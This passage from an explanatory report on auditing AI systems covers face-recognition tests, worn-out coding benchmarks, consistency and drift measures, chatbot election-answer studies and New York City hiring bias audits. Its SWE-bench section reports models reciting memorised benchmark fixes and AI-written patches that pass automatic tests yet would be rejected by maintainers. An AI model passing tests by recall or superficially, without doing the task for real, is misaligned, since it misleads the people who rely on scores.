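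The one-to-one test checks whether two photographs show the same person, as an airport gate does when it compares a traveller with a passport. A false positive is a *false match* between two different people, and a false negative is a *false non-match*. By March 2026 developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. A new algorithm from Iris ID ranked 112th on border photographs, its best category. At a threshold where one in a million pairs of different people would match, it missed 1.08% of pairs showing the same person. An airport using it under the same conditions would send about 11 of every 1,000 genuine travellers to a human officer.

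Rankings depend on the kind of photograph. An algorithm from the company ROC came fourth on mugshots and 14th when one of the two photographs showed a head turned by at least 45 degrees. In August, *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reported that the leading algorithms were converging on the older tests, so developers now compete more on difficult photographs and on differences between demographic groups. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported that those differences persisted in the September results.

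NIST's other test, called one-to-many or 1:N, searches for a face in a large gallery, as police do with an image from a security camera. This is harder because each search gives the algorithm many chances to be wrong. With a false match rate of one in a million, a search through a million strangers would produce one false match on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 63% if the errors were independent. In October, NIST began requiring new entrants to the one-to-many test to first reach a minimum accuracy on the one-to-one test (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*).

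NIST also publishes its corrections. It removed some images that did not belong in the test sets for its report on one-to-many searches and adjusted the results, as the report's list of changes shows (NIST, 2021). An auditor with a private test set may have made the same mistake without anyone noticing.

The tests measure algorithms and provide little information about how people use them. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) states that naming a product does not imply that the agency recommends it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to mistaken face matches by March 2026. One of the people arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant and was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking. A more accurate algorithm might have avoided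 the bad match, but the police could also have ruled her out by watching the surveillance footage, in which the suspect was not pregnant.

### How tests wear out

A public test becomes less useful as developers and their models are exposed to it. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs and feature requests from 12 open-source software projects. A model receives the code and a description of the problem and writes a fix, which hidden tests then check. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems, three engineers to each, and removed the unsuitable ones. Scores on it became standard in announcements of new models. The research group Epoch AI now marks the test "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

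OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems, mostly hidden tests that rejected correct fixes. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the problem description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

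Those 138 problems were the hard ones, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole test. Still, it means at least 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%, were flawed. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%. If nobody could solve those 82 on merit, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so the test could measure little further improvement.

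Some answers were also in the models' training data, because the problems come from public code that developers use for training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem over 15 turns, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or their official fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited part of a problem's description and fix, including the line numbers, when given only the problem's identification number.

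Faulty tests and prior exposure to the answers make each other worse. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting that the problem description did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from the software's release notes. A model that has seen the answers can pass a faulty test that a more capable model without that exposure would fail.

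OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the test's tasks were broken too.

Even a sound test measures the model together with its setup, so an auditor's report is incomplete if it gives a score without describing that setup. When Epoch AI upgraded the tools and working limits it gave to models in February 2026, their scores rose significantly. Epoch AI also deletes the later history of each project before a run, because a model could otherwise look up the fix a human wrote.

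An AI system's work can also pass a test without being useful. METR (2026) paid four maintainers from three of the software projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed the automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected many of them.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every published ranking have an audit trail that includes checks for leaked answers, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaner subset of problems. For a single audit, the simplest protection is to use fresh questions, as AVERI did when it tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unused prompts. The auditor can then compare the model's scores on fresh and public questions. A much lower score on the fresh ones suggests memorisation, but those questions may just be harder, so it helps to have some people answer both sets.

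### Consistency

A system is consistent if it gives the same answer to the same or an equivalent case. Auditors can measure *repeat-run agreement*, the share of cases that get the same answer when submitted twice. They can also test for *stability*, which means that changes that shouldn't matter, such as the file format of a résumé, make little or no difference to the result.

Accuracy alone can hide a lot of inconsistency. Suppose a system answers the same 100 yes-or-no questions twice and gets 90 right each time. If it gets questions 1 to 10 wrong in the first run and 11 to 20 wrong in the second, the runs disagree on 20 questions. If it gets the same ten wrong both times, the runs never disagree. If the mistakes are random and independent between runs, the expected disagreement is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. Accuracy is 90% in all three cases, but in the first, a rejected applicant might be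 accepted by applying again.

Repeat-run agreement can also overstate a tool's consistency. A tool that rejected 90% of applicants at random would give the same result twice for 82% of them, because most would be rejected both times. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest possible improvement over chance. If the observed agreement is 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

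For tools that give scores, psychologists usually express reliability as a correlation between repeated measurements. Rhea and colleagues cite a textbook standard of 0.80 for comparing groups and, for decisions about individuals, a bare minimum of 0.90, with 0.95 desirable. Even at 0.90, if scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the typical error in one score is 10 × √(1 − 0.90), or about 3.2 points, so two equally suitable applicants would often score four or five points apart.

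A 2022 audit tested two personality-prediction tools, Humantic AI and Crystal, without the companies' help. Humantic AI reported that Apple, PayPal and McKinsey used its product, and Crystal claimed customers at 90% of Fortune 500 companies, though neither separated hiring from other uses such as sales. The researchers checked whether the products met the assumptions built into them, not whether personality predicts job performance. For example, the companies accepted either a résumé or a LinkedIn profile, so both inputs should have produced similar personality scores for the same person.

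Both tools gave substantially different results depending on whether they received a résumé or a LinkedIn profile. Crystal also frequently changed its scores when the same résumé arrived as plain text instead of a PDF. A LinkedIn profile contains different information from a résumé, which could explain the first inconsistency but not the second. Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither tool could count as a valid testing instrument. The products may have changed since then, but the method is still useful because auditors need only black-box access and don't have to know the right answer.

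Stability is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it. A tool that gave every applicant 50 points would be perfectly stable.

The problem is worse with chatbots, because they normally choose their words with some randomness. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, asked six chatbots the same voting questions in English and Spanish (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). The rules for registering to vote in Arizona, for example, don't depend on the language of the question, so the comparison tests stability. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell only from 89% to 82%, while Meta's Muse Spark fell from 61% to 38%.

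With 900 answers in each language, a gap of 16 points is far too large to be sampling error. But the researchers asked each question only once per language, so they can't tell whether any particular difference came from the language or from the chatbot's ordinary randomness. The rankings are also imprecise because each chatbot answered only 150 questions in English. GPT-5.5's lead over Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, 89% to 84%, is within the margin of error.

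Asking each question repeatedly would help with both problems. Suppose an auditor asks each question ten times and finds that 90% of all answers are right. If the chatbot is always right on nine questions out of ten and always wrong on the tenth, a developer can find the questions it gets wrong and fix the answers. If it has a 90% chance of being right on every question, it will get all ten attempts right on only about 35% of them, and a user could get a wrong answer to any question. Auditors should therefore report the share of questions answered correctly every time as well as the average. States United's *AI and Elections*, published in August 2026, found that ChatGPT and Google's AI still answered common voter questions inconsistently even as the accuracy of AI platforms improved.

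### Stale answers

A system can be out of date because its information is old, the cases it handles have changed, or nobody has tested it recently, and each of these problems needs a different check.

Outdated information is the easiest problem to see. In a face-recognition system, the stored photograph becomes outdated as the person ages. NIST added a table showing how false negatives increase with the time between two photographs. Its one-to-one test also has a separate category for mugshots taken at least 12 years apart.

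Voting rules go out of date faster because states can change them between elections. A voter who relies on old instructions may miss a new deadline or turn up without the right identification. In the ISD test, 6% of the English answers were outdated.

To grade such answers, the auditor needs an up-to-date reference. The ISD researchers compiled full answers from official sources before grading, and checked for recent lawsuits and changes in the law. They graded *outdated* answers, such as a deadline from the last election, separately from other inaccuracies. The distinction helps developers because the remedies differ. An outdated answer points to a problem with the chatbot's sources. All six chatbots gave some outdated answers, even though the researchers wanted web search switched on. One in five of DeepSeek's English answers relied on past election cycles.

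Headline error rates depend heavily on what the testers count as an error. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that the company Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections. The ISD figure was 29%, and more than half of that came from answers that were correct but left out something a voter needed. Only 12% of all answers were outdated or inaccurate. The two studies also asked different questions, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

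A company may also object to how testers reached its chatbot. Researchers often send questions through a developer interface, which programmers use to build a model into other products. This interface may lack safeguards that the company adds to its own website or app.

Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported on a 2024 test that used developer interfaces. A Meta spokesperson called the analysis "meaningless" because the public would not put election questions to that version of its model. Proof News replied that voters may unknowingly use these models through apps that other companies have built on them. Both points are reasonable, since a test through the developer interface is good evidence about those apps but weaker evidence about the company's own chatbot. The ISD researchers list their use of developer interfaces for five of their six chatbots among their study's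 limitations.

An auditor could settle most of such a dispute by putting the same questions to both versions on the same day and counting those that only one version fails. If the developer interface alone fails on 18 questions and the website alone on 4, the company has a good case, but not if the split is 12 to 10. Each question should go to both versions several times, so that random variation isn't mistaken for a difference between them.

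### Drift

Drift is a change over time in the data a system meets, or in its behaviour, that makes earlier test results unreliable. A hiring tool that worked well on last year's applicants may start receiving applications for a different kind of job. The auditor won't learn for months whether the new hires are any good, but can check in the meantime whether the applicants, or their scores, still look like those in the audit.

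A common measure is the *population stability index* (PSI). The auditor sorts the cases into bins and compares each bin's current share of cases, p, with its share at the time of the audit, q. The index is the sum over all bins of (p − q) × ln(p/q), where ln is the natural logarithm. It is zero when the two sets of shares match and grows as they diverge. Here is the calculation for a hiring tool with three tiers.

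| Tier | Share at the audit (q) | Share now (p) | p − q | ln(p/q) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| **Medium** | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **High** | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| **PSI** | | | | | **0.063** |

Analysts often treat a value below 0.1 as little change and one above 0.25 as a large change. By that rule of thumb, there has been little change here, even though the share of applicants in the high tier has grown by half. An employer that interviews everyone in that tier would notice the increase.

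The index also tends to be higher when samples are small. If nothing has changed, its expected value is roughly the number of bins minus one, multiplied by (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the numbers of cases in the two periods. With ten bins and 100 applicants in each period, that is 0.18, so chance alone would usually produce what looks like moderate drift. With 10,000 applicants in each period, it is 0.0018. The choice of bins also affects the result, and the index can't be calculated if a bin is empty unless the auditor merges it with another.

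A more serious limit is that the PSI doesn't measure whether the scores are still right. Suppose an employer moves its customer service from telephone calls to text chat. The same sorts of people apply and get the same scores, so the PSI is zero. But if the tool gives high marks for a pleasant speaking voice, it no longer picks the best people. The auditor can find this out only from later outcomes, such as performance reviews. The PSI can also rise when nothing is wrong, for example because a successful recruitment campaign brings in better applicants.

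PSI works best as a signal that someone should look more closely. It could be one of the gauges in O'Neil's cockpit, with a threshold that depends on the number of applicants.

### The age of the audit

An audit can be out of date even when the system's information is current. The ISD researchers collected the chatbots' answers in mid-June 2026, almost five months before the US midterm elections. They warned that states might change their rules and developers might adjust their chatbots before the vote, so an answer marked accurate in June could be wrong by the autumn. A voter in November would have learned little from the audit about what a chatbot was likely to get wrong that week.

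Auditing at fixed intervals is simple but rather arbitrary. If a developer updates a hiring tool every month, a yearly audit leaves up to 11 updates untested, while a tool that hasn't been updated may need only a check for drift. Chatbots are harder to audit on a schedule because a provider can change the underlying model without changing the name.

Epoch AI's page for SWE-bench Verified lists each revision of the test with a date, a version number and a note on whether Epoch expects it to affect existing scores. After a large upgrade in February 2026, Epoch retested key models and removed the older results from its default graph. An audit report could similarly state the dates of the test data and the system version tested, and list the events that would require a new test, such as an update to the model, a change in the law or a drift reading above an agreed limit.

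## How do auditors measure bias, and how far can published bias audits be trusted?

A bias audit compares a system's results across groups, such as men and women. The most common measure requires only the number of people in each group who applied and the number the tool chose, so auditors can use it even for hiring, where accuracy is hard to measure. Since July 2023, New York City has required some employers to publish this measure every year, and researchers have reviewed the results.

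### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a hiring tool picks 50 of the men and 40 of the women for an interview. A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants that the tool picks, so the rates are 50% for men and 40% for women. A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so the women's is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. This example comes from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of New York's published audits.

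Under the four-fifths rule, US enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice puts a group at a disadvantage. In the example, the women's ratio is exactly 0.8, and one fewer interview would put it below the limit. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". An employer whose tool falls below 0.8 hasn't necessarily broken the law.

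The impact ratio doesn't account for how many people applied, so investigators also test whether chance could explain the gap. They usually divide the difference between the two selection rates by its standard error and look for a result of at least 1.96. With 100 men and 100 women, the result is 1.4, so chance could easily explain the gap. With 1,000 of each and the same selection rates, the impact ratio is still 0.8, but the result is 4.5, and chance is a very poor explanation.

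A high ratio can also hide a large difference in rejections. If a tool passes 98% of men and 96% of women, the women's ratio is 0.98, but the tool rejects women twice as often.

Some tools give each applicant a score and leave the choice to the employer. For these tools, New York has auditors calculate the impact ratio from each group's *scoring rate*, which is the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants. But few employers interview exactly the top half. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the official impact ratio is 1. If the employer then interviews only the top 20 people, of whom 16 are men and 4 are women, the ratio for getting an interview is 0.25. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring the gap at every point in the range of scores.

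### Equal selection or equal errors

Equal selection rates are only one idea of fairness. An auditor could also check whether the tool makes mistakes equally often for each group. Suppose the job requires a forklift licence, which 60 of the 100 men and 40 of the 100 women hold (the groups' *base rates*). The tool misreads some application forms, so it picks 90% of the licence holders in each group and 10% of everyone else. Its error rates are the same for men and women, yet it selects 58 men (54 with a licence and 4 without) and 42 women (36 and 6). The impact ratio is 0.72, which fails the four-fifths rule.

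The developer could bring the ratio of selection rates up to 1 by making the tool select 50 people from each group. But even if the tool read every form perfectly, it would then have to turn away 10 men with licences and accept 10 women without them. It would wrongly reject 17% of the qualified men and none of the qualified women, so its error rates would differ between the groups.

Making the tool more accurate does not solve this problem. Let b be a group's base rate, T the share of qualified people the tool selects, and F the share of unqualified people it selects. The group's selection rate is T × b + F × (1 − b). If T and F are the same for both groups, the gap between their selection rates is (T − F) multiplied by the gap between their base rates. In the example, that is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 percentage points, the difference between 58% and 42%. The gap disappears only if the base rates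 are equal or if T equals F, and a tool with T equal to F is useless because it selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate.

When a job requires a forklift licence, equal error rates seem a better standard than equal selection rates, though an employer that could train a driver in a week might not need to require the licence. Most hiring tools predict something much vaguer, such as good performance, and a tool with equal error rates can still be unfair if past managers' prejudices shaped the record of who performed well. Testing for equal selection rates has a practical advantage because nobody has to decide who was qualified.

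Auditors can also send in pairs of applications that differ in one detail. The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* describes an experiment in which researchers answered job adverts with matched résumés, under either White-sounding names such as Emily and Greg or Black-sounding names such as Lakisha and Jamal. The résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. An auditor can run the same test on software far more cheaply, but the test shows only whether the name changes the decision. A tool that favours certain neighbourhoods could treat both résumés in every pair identically, because they carry the same kind of address, and still select far fewer Black applicants in practice.

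These tests can give conflicting results for the same tool, and the chapter warns against treating a pass on any of them as proof that the tool is fair.

### What New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, classify or recommend candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website, and must tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice has to explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

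The auditor calculates selection or scoring rates, and the resulting impact ratios, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two, such as Asian women. The required audit doesn't cover age, disability or pregnancy. The auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still give that group's size and rate. It must also state how many of the people the tool assessed are of unknown sex or race.

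Auditors normally have to use historical data, meaning records of real candidates the tool has assessed. They may pool records from several employers, but an employer that has already used the tool can rely on a pooled audit only if it gave the auditor its own records. If there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, which the city's rules define as any data that is not historical. The summary then has to explain why the auditor used test data and where it came from.

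New York City's Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". Three of the 12 Asian women score above the median, a rate of 25%, compared with 75% for Hispanic men, so the women's impact ratio is 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without violating the law, although the applicants could still sue under other discrimination laws. Local Law 144's fines are for failing to test, publish or notify. They are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

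The groups in this example are also too small to prove much. If two more of the 12 women had scored above the median, their ratio would have been 0.56.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every bias audit published from July 2023, when the law took effect, to early November 2024. They knew of no public register, so they spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, software vendors and auditors. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one position as one audit. Some companies had overwritten an old report by posting a new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the team had properly saved a copy. The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

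In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. When the researchers counted each audit's results by sex and by race separately, 23% of those results included a ratio below 0.8. The per-audit figure is higher because one low ratio anywhere in an audit is enough for the whole audit to count. All the ratios below 0.8 involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

The 53% is not the share of tools that discriminate, because a low impact ratio can arise by chance. Suppose a tool scores applicants at random, with 25 in each of the 14 combinations of sex and race. The luckiest group will typically have about 67% of its members above the median and the unluckiest about 33%, which gives an impact ratio of roughly 0.5. The city doesn't require auditors to test whether each ratio is statistically significant, so readers have to do it themselves from the published counts.

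54% of the audits reported an impact ratio above 1. The legal definition rules this out, because no group can have a higher selection rate than the most selected group. Most of these audits came from one firm, DCI Consulting Group, whose way of combining data sometimes led it to compare groups with one that wasn't the most selected.

The choice of comparison group can determine whether a result looks acceptable. Suppose a tool selects 60% of group A, 50% of group B and 40% of group C. The law's method divides each group's rate by the highest rate, which gives group C a ratio of 0.67. An auditor who compared every group with group B instead would report 1.2 for group A and 0.8 for group C, even though the tool's selection rates were the same.

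Many reports also left out basic facts. The researchers could not identify the job in 62% of the audits or the date when the employer began using the tool in 86%. The lack of version numbers made it hard to compare one year with the next. Some reports gave selection rates that didn't match the numbers of applicants in the same table. Several employers appeared to have posted the same underlying results, so readers couldn't tell how much of the data in a report, if any, came from the employer that posted it.

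Some auditors and vendors nevertheless drew sweeping conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but its public report omitted the number of applicants in each group and, as far as the researchers could tell, the number with missing data. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked race or sex data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

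### What missing data does to an impact ratio

Applicants often decline to state their race or sex, and some employers never ask. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants, and a few lacked it for well over half. Auditors leave these people out of the calculation, which is harmless only if the tool treated them much like everyone else.

The researchers calculated how much applicants whose group is unknown could change an impact ratio. Suppose a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and there are *x* applicants whose group is unknown. Assume first that all *x* belong to this group. The group's selection rate is then s / (a + x) if the tool rejected all *x*, and (s + x) / (a + x) if it selected them all. Dividing each rate by the selection rate of the most selected group, which stays the same, gives the lowest and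 highest possible impact ratios under this assumption.

In the earlier example, the tool selected 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men. If the tool also assessed 50 applicants of unknown sex, and all of them were women, the selection rate for women could be anywhere from 40 / 150, or 26.7%, if none of the 50 were selected, to 90 / 150, or 60%, if all were. Dividing by the men's 50% gives a range from about 0.53 to 1.2. At the top of that range, women would be the most selected group, so by the city's definition their ratio would be 1 and the men's would be 0.83. The published ratio of 0.8 is therefore compatible with either serious bias against women or a mild advantage for them.

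The auditor could also report how many of the 50 the tool selected, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. This can narrow the range, but sometimes not by much. If the tool selected 25 of the 50, all 25 it rejected could still be women and all 25 it selected could be men. The women's rate would then be 40 / 125 and the men's 75 / 125, and the ratio would again be 0.53.

The city's other worked example has 2,571 applicants of known sex and another 250 whose sex or race is unknown. Women's impact ratio is 0.979, and it would still be about 0.81 if all 250 were women and the tool rejected them, so the result for women is fairly robust. The ratio for Native American applicants is 0.85, but there are only 41 of them, and the same check gives a range from 0.12 to 1.78, which is too wide to be of much use.

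When the researchers applied this method to the real audits that disclosed the number of unknowns, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. A real audit is unlikely to have all its missing applicants in one group, so the researchers also tried a milder assumption, that the missing applicants are divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. In the earlier example, 25 of the 50 unknowns would then be women, and the range would narrow to between 0.64 and 1.04 if the men's rate stayed at 50%. Under this assumption, 28% of the real ratios could have been below 0.8. Based on earlier research, the team thought this proportional split was also unlikely. The two percentages show how easily missing data could change the published ratios, but they don't estimate how many tools are biased.

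### An audit of random numbers

The recruitment company Landed (2024) published an audit with no missing data because its auditor, Conductor AI, invented the applicants. Landed doesn't record applicants' sex or race, so Conductor AI created 35,000 fictional applicants, with 5,000 in each of seven racial or ethnic categories and equal numbers of men and women. It gave each one a random score between 0 and 100, using a standard Python function.

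The audit tested the output of Python's random number generator, so its results don't show whether an AI system is biased. Men and women both had an impact ratio of 1.00, every racial group was at 0.98 or above, and the lowest ratio for any combination of sex and race was 0.95. With 2,500 people in each combination, chance alone would produce differences of about this size.

Landed's software had no part in producing the scores, so the table would look the same even if the software rejected every woman who applied. The auditor discloses in the report how it made the data, and a careful reader can work this out. An applicant who saw only the table of ratios near 1 would probably take it as good news about Landed. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of the reports in their collection used test data. Some of the data were random scores, and in at least one case the data gave every group the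 same selection rate.

Test data can be useful. The auditor could have written realistic applications, run them through Landed's software in matched pairs with different names, and compared the scores. This would still miss some kinds of bias, but the results would depend on the tool. The auditor could also have asked a sample of real applicants to volunteer their sex and race, or estimated these characteristics, as ORCAA does for its clients.

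### Bias that disappears in the average

An audit that uses real applicants and the right formula can still miss bias, because the law lets auditors pool data from different jobs and employers. In Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026), Sarah Bana, an economist who has studied such data, gives the example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. The made-up numbers below show how pooling could hide this bias.

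| Job | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warehouse** | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 (White) |
| **Finance** | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 (Black) |
| **Both jobs together** | 90 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0.90 (Black) |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, but the pooled figures pass it comfortably. Hiring that favors Black applicants for the warehouse job does not help Black applicants for the finance job.

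*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found roughly this pattern in about 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the applicants had played online games made by the vendor pymetrics, whose models used the results to recommend some applicants and not others. Pymetrics supplied the data but had no power to edit or veto the research.

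Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The researchers then examined each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the false alarms expected from hundreds of tests. Of the 772 positions with enough data, 10.6% had adverse impact against Black applicants. These positions were popular and received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions had adverse impact, and those positions received about 15% of their applications.

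Pymetrics had tried to prevent this by constraining its models during training to avoid adverse impact. Outside researchers paid by the company had earlier inspected seven of the models and confirmed that it did so. But a model that avoids adverse impact on its training data can still produce it among the people who actually apply.

The study is also missing data, since about 60% of applicants had not stated their race. It covers only one vendor, whose games differ a lot from software that reads résumés. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't determine whether the recommendations predicted job performance well, or whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. Still, their advice to measure each position separately is well supported, because US employment guidelines already assess adverse impact job by job. The city's worked example, however, appears to merge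 several employers' data into one table.

They also found that, among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% for all ten, which is more than would happen if each decision were independent. An applicant who does badly in one vendor's games may therefore be rejected by many employers. The impact ratios in a bias audit compare groups, so they can't show that the same individuals are rejected repeatedly.

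### Employers that publish nothing

The published audits may also be unrepresentative. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because the city's rules leave it largely to employers to decide whether their tool is covered. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by people. Suppose two companies buy the same scoring software. The first needs an audit because it gives the score 40% of the weight and experience and education 30% each. If the second gives experience 40% and the score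 30%, it doesn't need one, and applicants can't see the weights at either company.

Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, meaning that an outsider finds no evidence of compliance but can't establish non-compliance. An employer that hasn't posted an audit may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that its tool falls outside the rules, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have posted the report somewhere hard to find, or commissioned an audit and kept the results private.

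An employer might keep an audit private because publishing a low ratio could invite a discrimination lawsuit. At $1,500 a day, a year of fines comes to at most $547,500, and a lawsuit could cost much more. If employers with bad results are less likely to publish, the published ratios will be higher on average than the ratios for all employers. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the students' 13 distinct reports were above 0.8, but this figure covers only employers who chose to publish and can't be extended to the rest.

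The 96% is also less reassuring than it seems, even for those employers, because a full audit can contain more than 20 impact ratios. If each of 20 ratios had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 56% of audits would have at least one ratio that low, close to the 53% in the later collection.

Published bias audits are therefore most useful when they report evidence of bias. A low ratio based on many real applicants for one job, few of them with unknown demographics, is a good reason to investigate. A high ratio means much less unless the reader knows that the data came from that employer's own applicants and that the auditor didn't combine different jobs. Even a good result covers only the groups in the table, so it doesn't show whether the tool is biased against older or disabled applicants.

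### What auditors would change

Some auditors are dissatisfied with the law too. The auditing firm Eticas built software to automate the calculations the city requires. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), written by two of its staff, describes the problems they noticed. Eticas sells a broader audit than the law requires, so it would benefit from stricter rules, but the academic researchers make several of the same criticisms.

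The firm wants audits to use only data from the past 12 months and from hiring relevant to New York. It suspected from the mix of groups in some published audits that the data came from elsewhere. It also wants to abolish the 2% exemption. Men of two or more races make up 1.57% of the city's population, and Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander men about 0.02%, so an auditor whose data had a similar mix could leave out both groups' impact ratios.

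These two proposals conflict, because limiting the data to one year and one city leaves fewer applicants and makes the figures for small groups even less reliable. If an employer's 1,000 applicants matched the city's population, about 16 would be men of two or more races, and probably none would be Pacific Islander men. Publishing every group's figures with a margin of error would be better than hiding the small groups or presenting their ratios as precise.

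Galdon Clavell and González Sendino also argue that an impact ratio alone can't establish fairness. They would check whether the tool relies on proxies for race, such as an applicant's language, and follow applicants through later interviews and job offers, since a human decision can undo or worsen what the software did. They want the city to enforce a standard.

Their most practical idea for dealing with dishonest data is that regulators could pick a small share of audited systems at random and run each one alongside its developer and auditor to check the results. The Landed audit would have failed such a check, since the scores in its table didn't come from the company's software.

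The city had adopted none of this by mid-2026. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's rules page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, still listed the version of the rules that took effect on 5 July 2023. The State Comptroller called the department's enforcement of the law "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

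The department has since gained money, staff and a research and analytics division. In November, WilmerHale, the law firm that published *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools and prepare for investigations. The proposed rules on its list concern hidden fees and AI chatbots, not bias audits. Federal policy is less settled because a 2025 executive order put liability for disparate impact under scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues thought the order's implications for employment law were unclear.

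## What does an AI label or certificate tell its reader?

A published bias audit gives readers a table of numbers they can check. Most labels are much shorter. A label that summarises months of outside testing can look like one that only states the developer's own claim.

AI labels fall roughly into four types. In a *supplier's declaration*, the developer describes its own product and reports its own tests. IBM's FactSheets are one design. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed another, the model card, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card is a short document about a single model. In a *disclosure table*, the developer usually fills in the information but somebody else chooses the rows, as with the nutrition panel on a cereal box. Holland, Hosny and colleagues designed one for datasets in *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018). A *product certificate* gives an outsider's opinion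 of one system. ORCAA's seal for Rentlogic was an early example, and some newer certificates cover the security of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. A *management-system certificate* covers how an organisation runs its AI work.

| Type of label | What it covers | Who checks the claims | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supplier's declaration** | A model or service | Often nobody outside the company | The supplier left out its worst results |
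| **Disclosure table** | A dataset or tool | Sometimes a regulator | Every row is filled in, and the tool performs badly |
| **Product certificate** | One system | An outside auditor | The customer is using a later version |
| **Management-system certificate** | An organisation's procedures | A certification body | A well-run company sells an inaccurate tool |

### The market for lemons

The usual economic argument for labels comes from George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). The seller of a used car knows whether it is a lemon, or bad car, but the buyer doesn't. Buyers therefore offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars find this too low and stop selling, which lowers the average quality and then the price. Arnold and colleagues argued that standard declarations could prevent this in the market for AI services.

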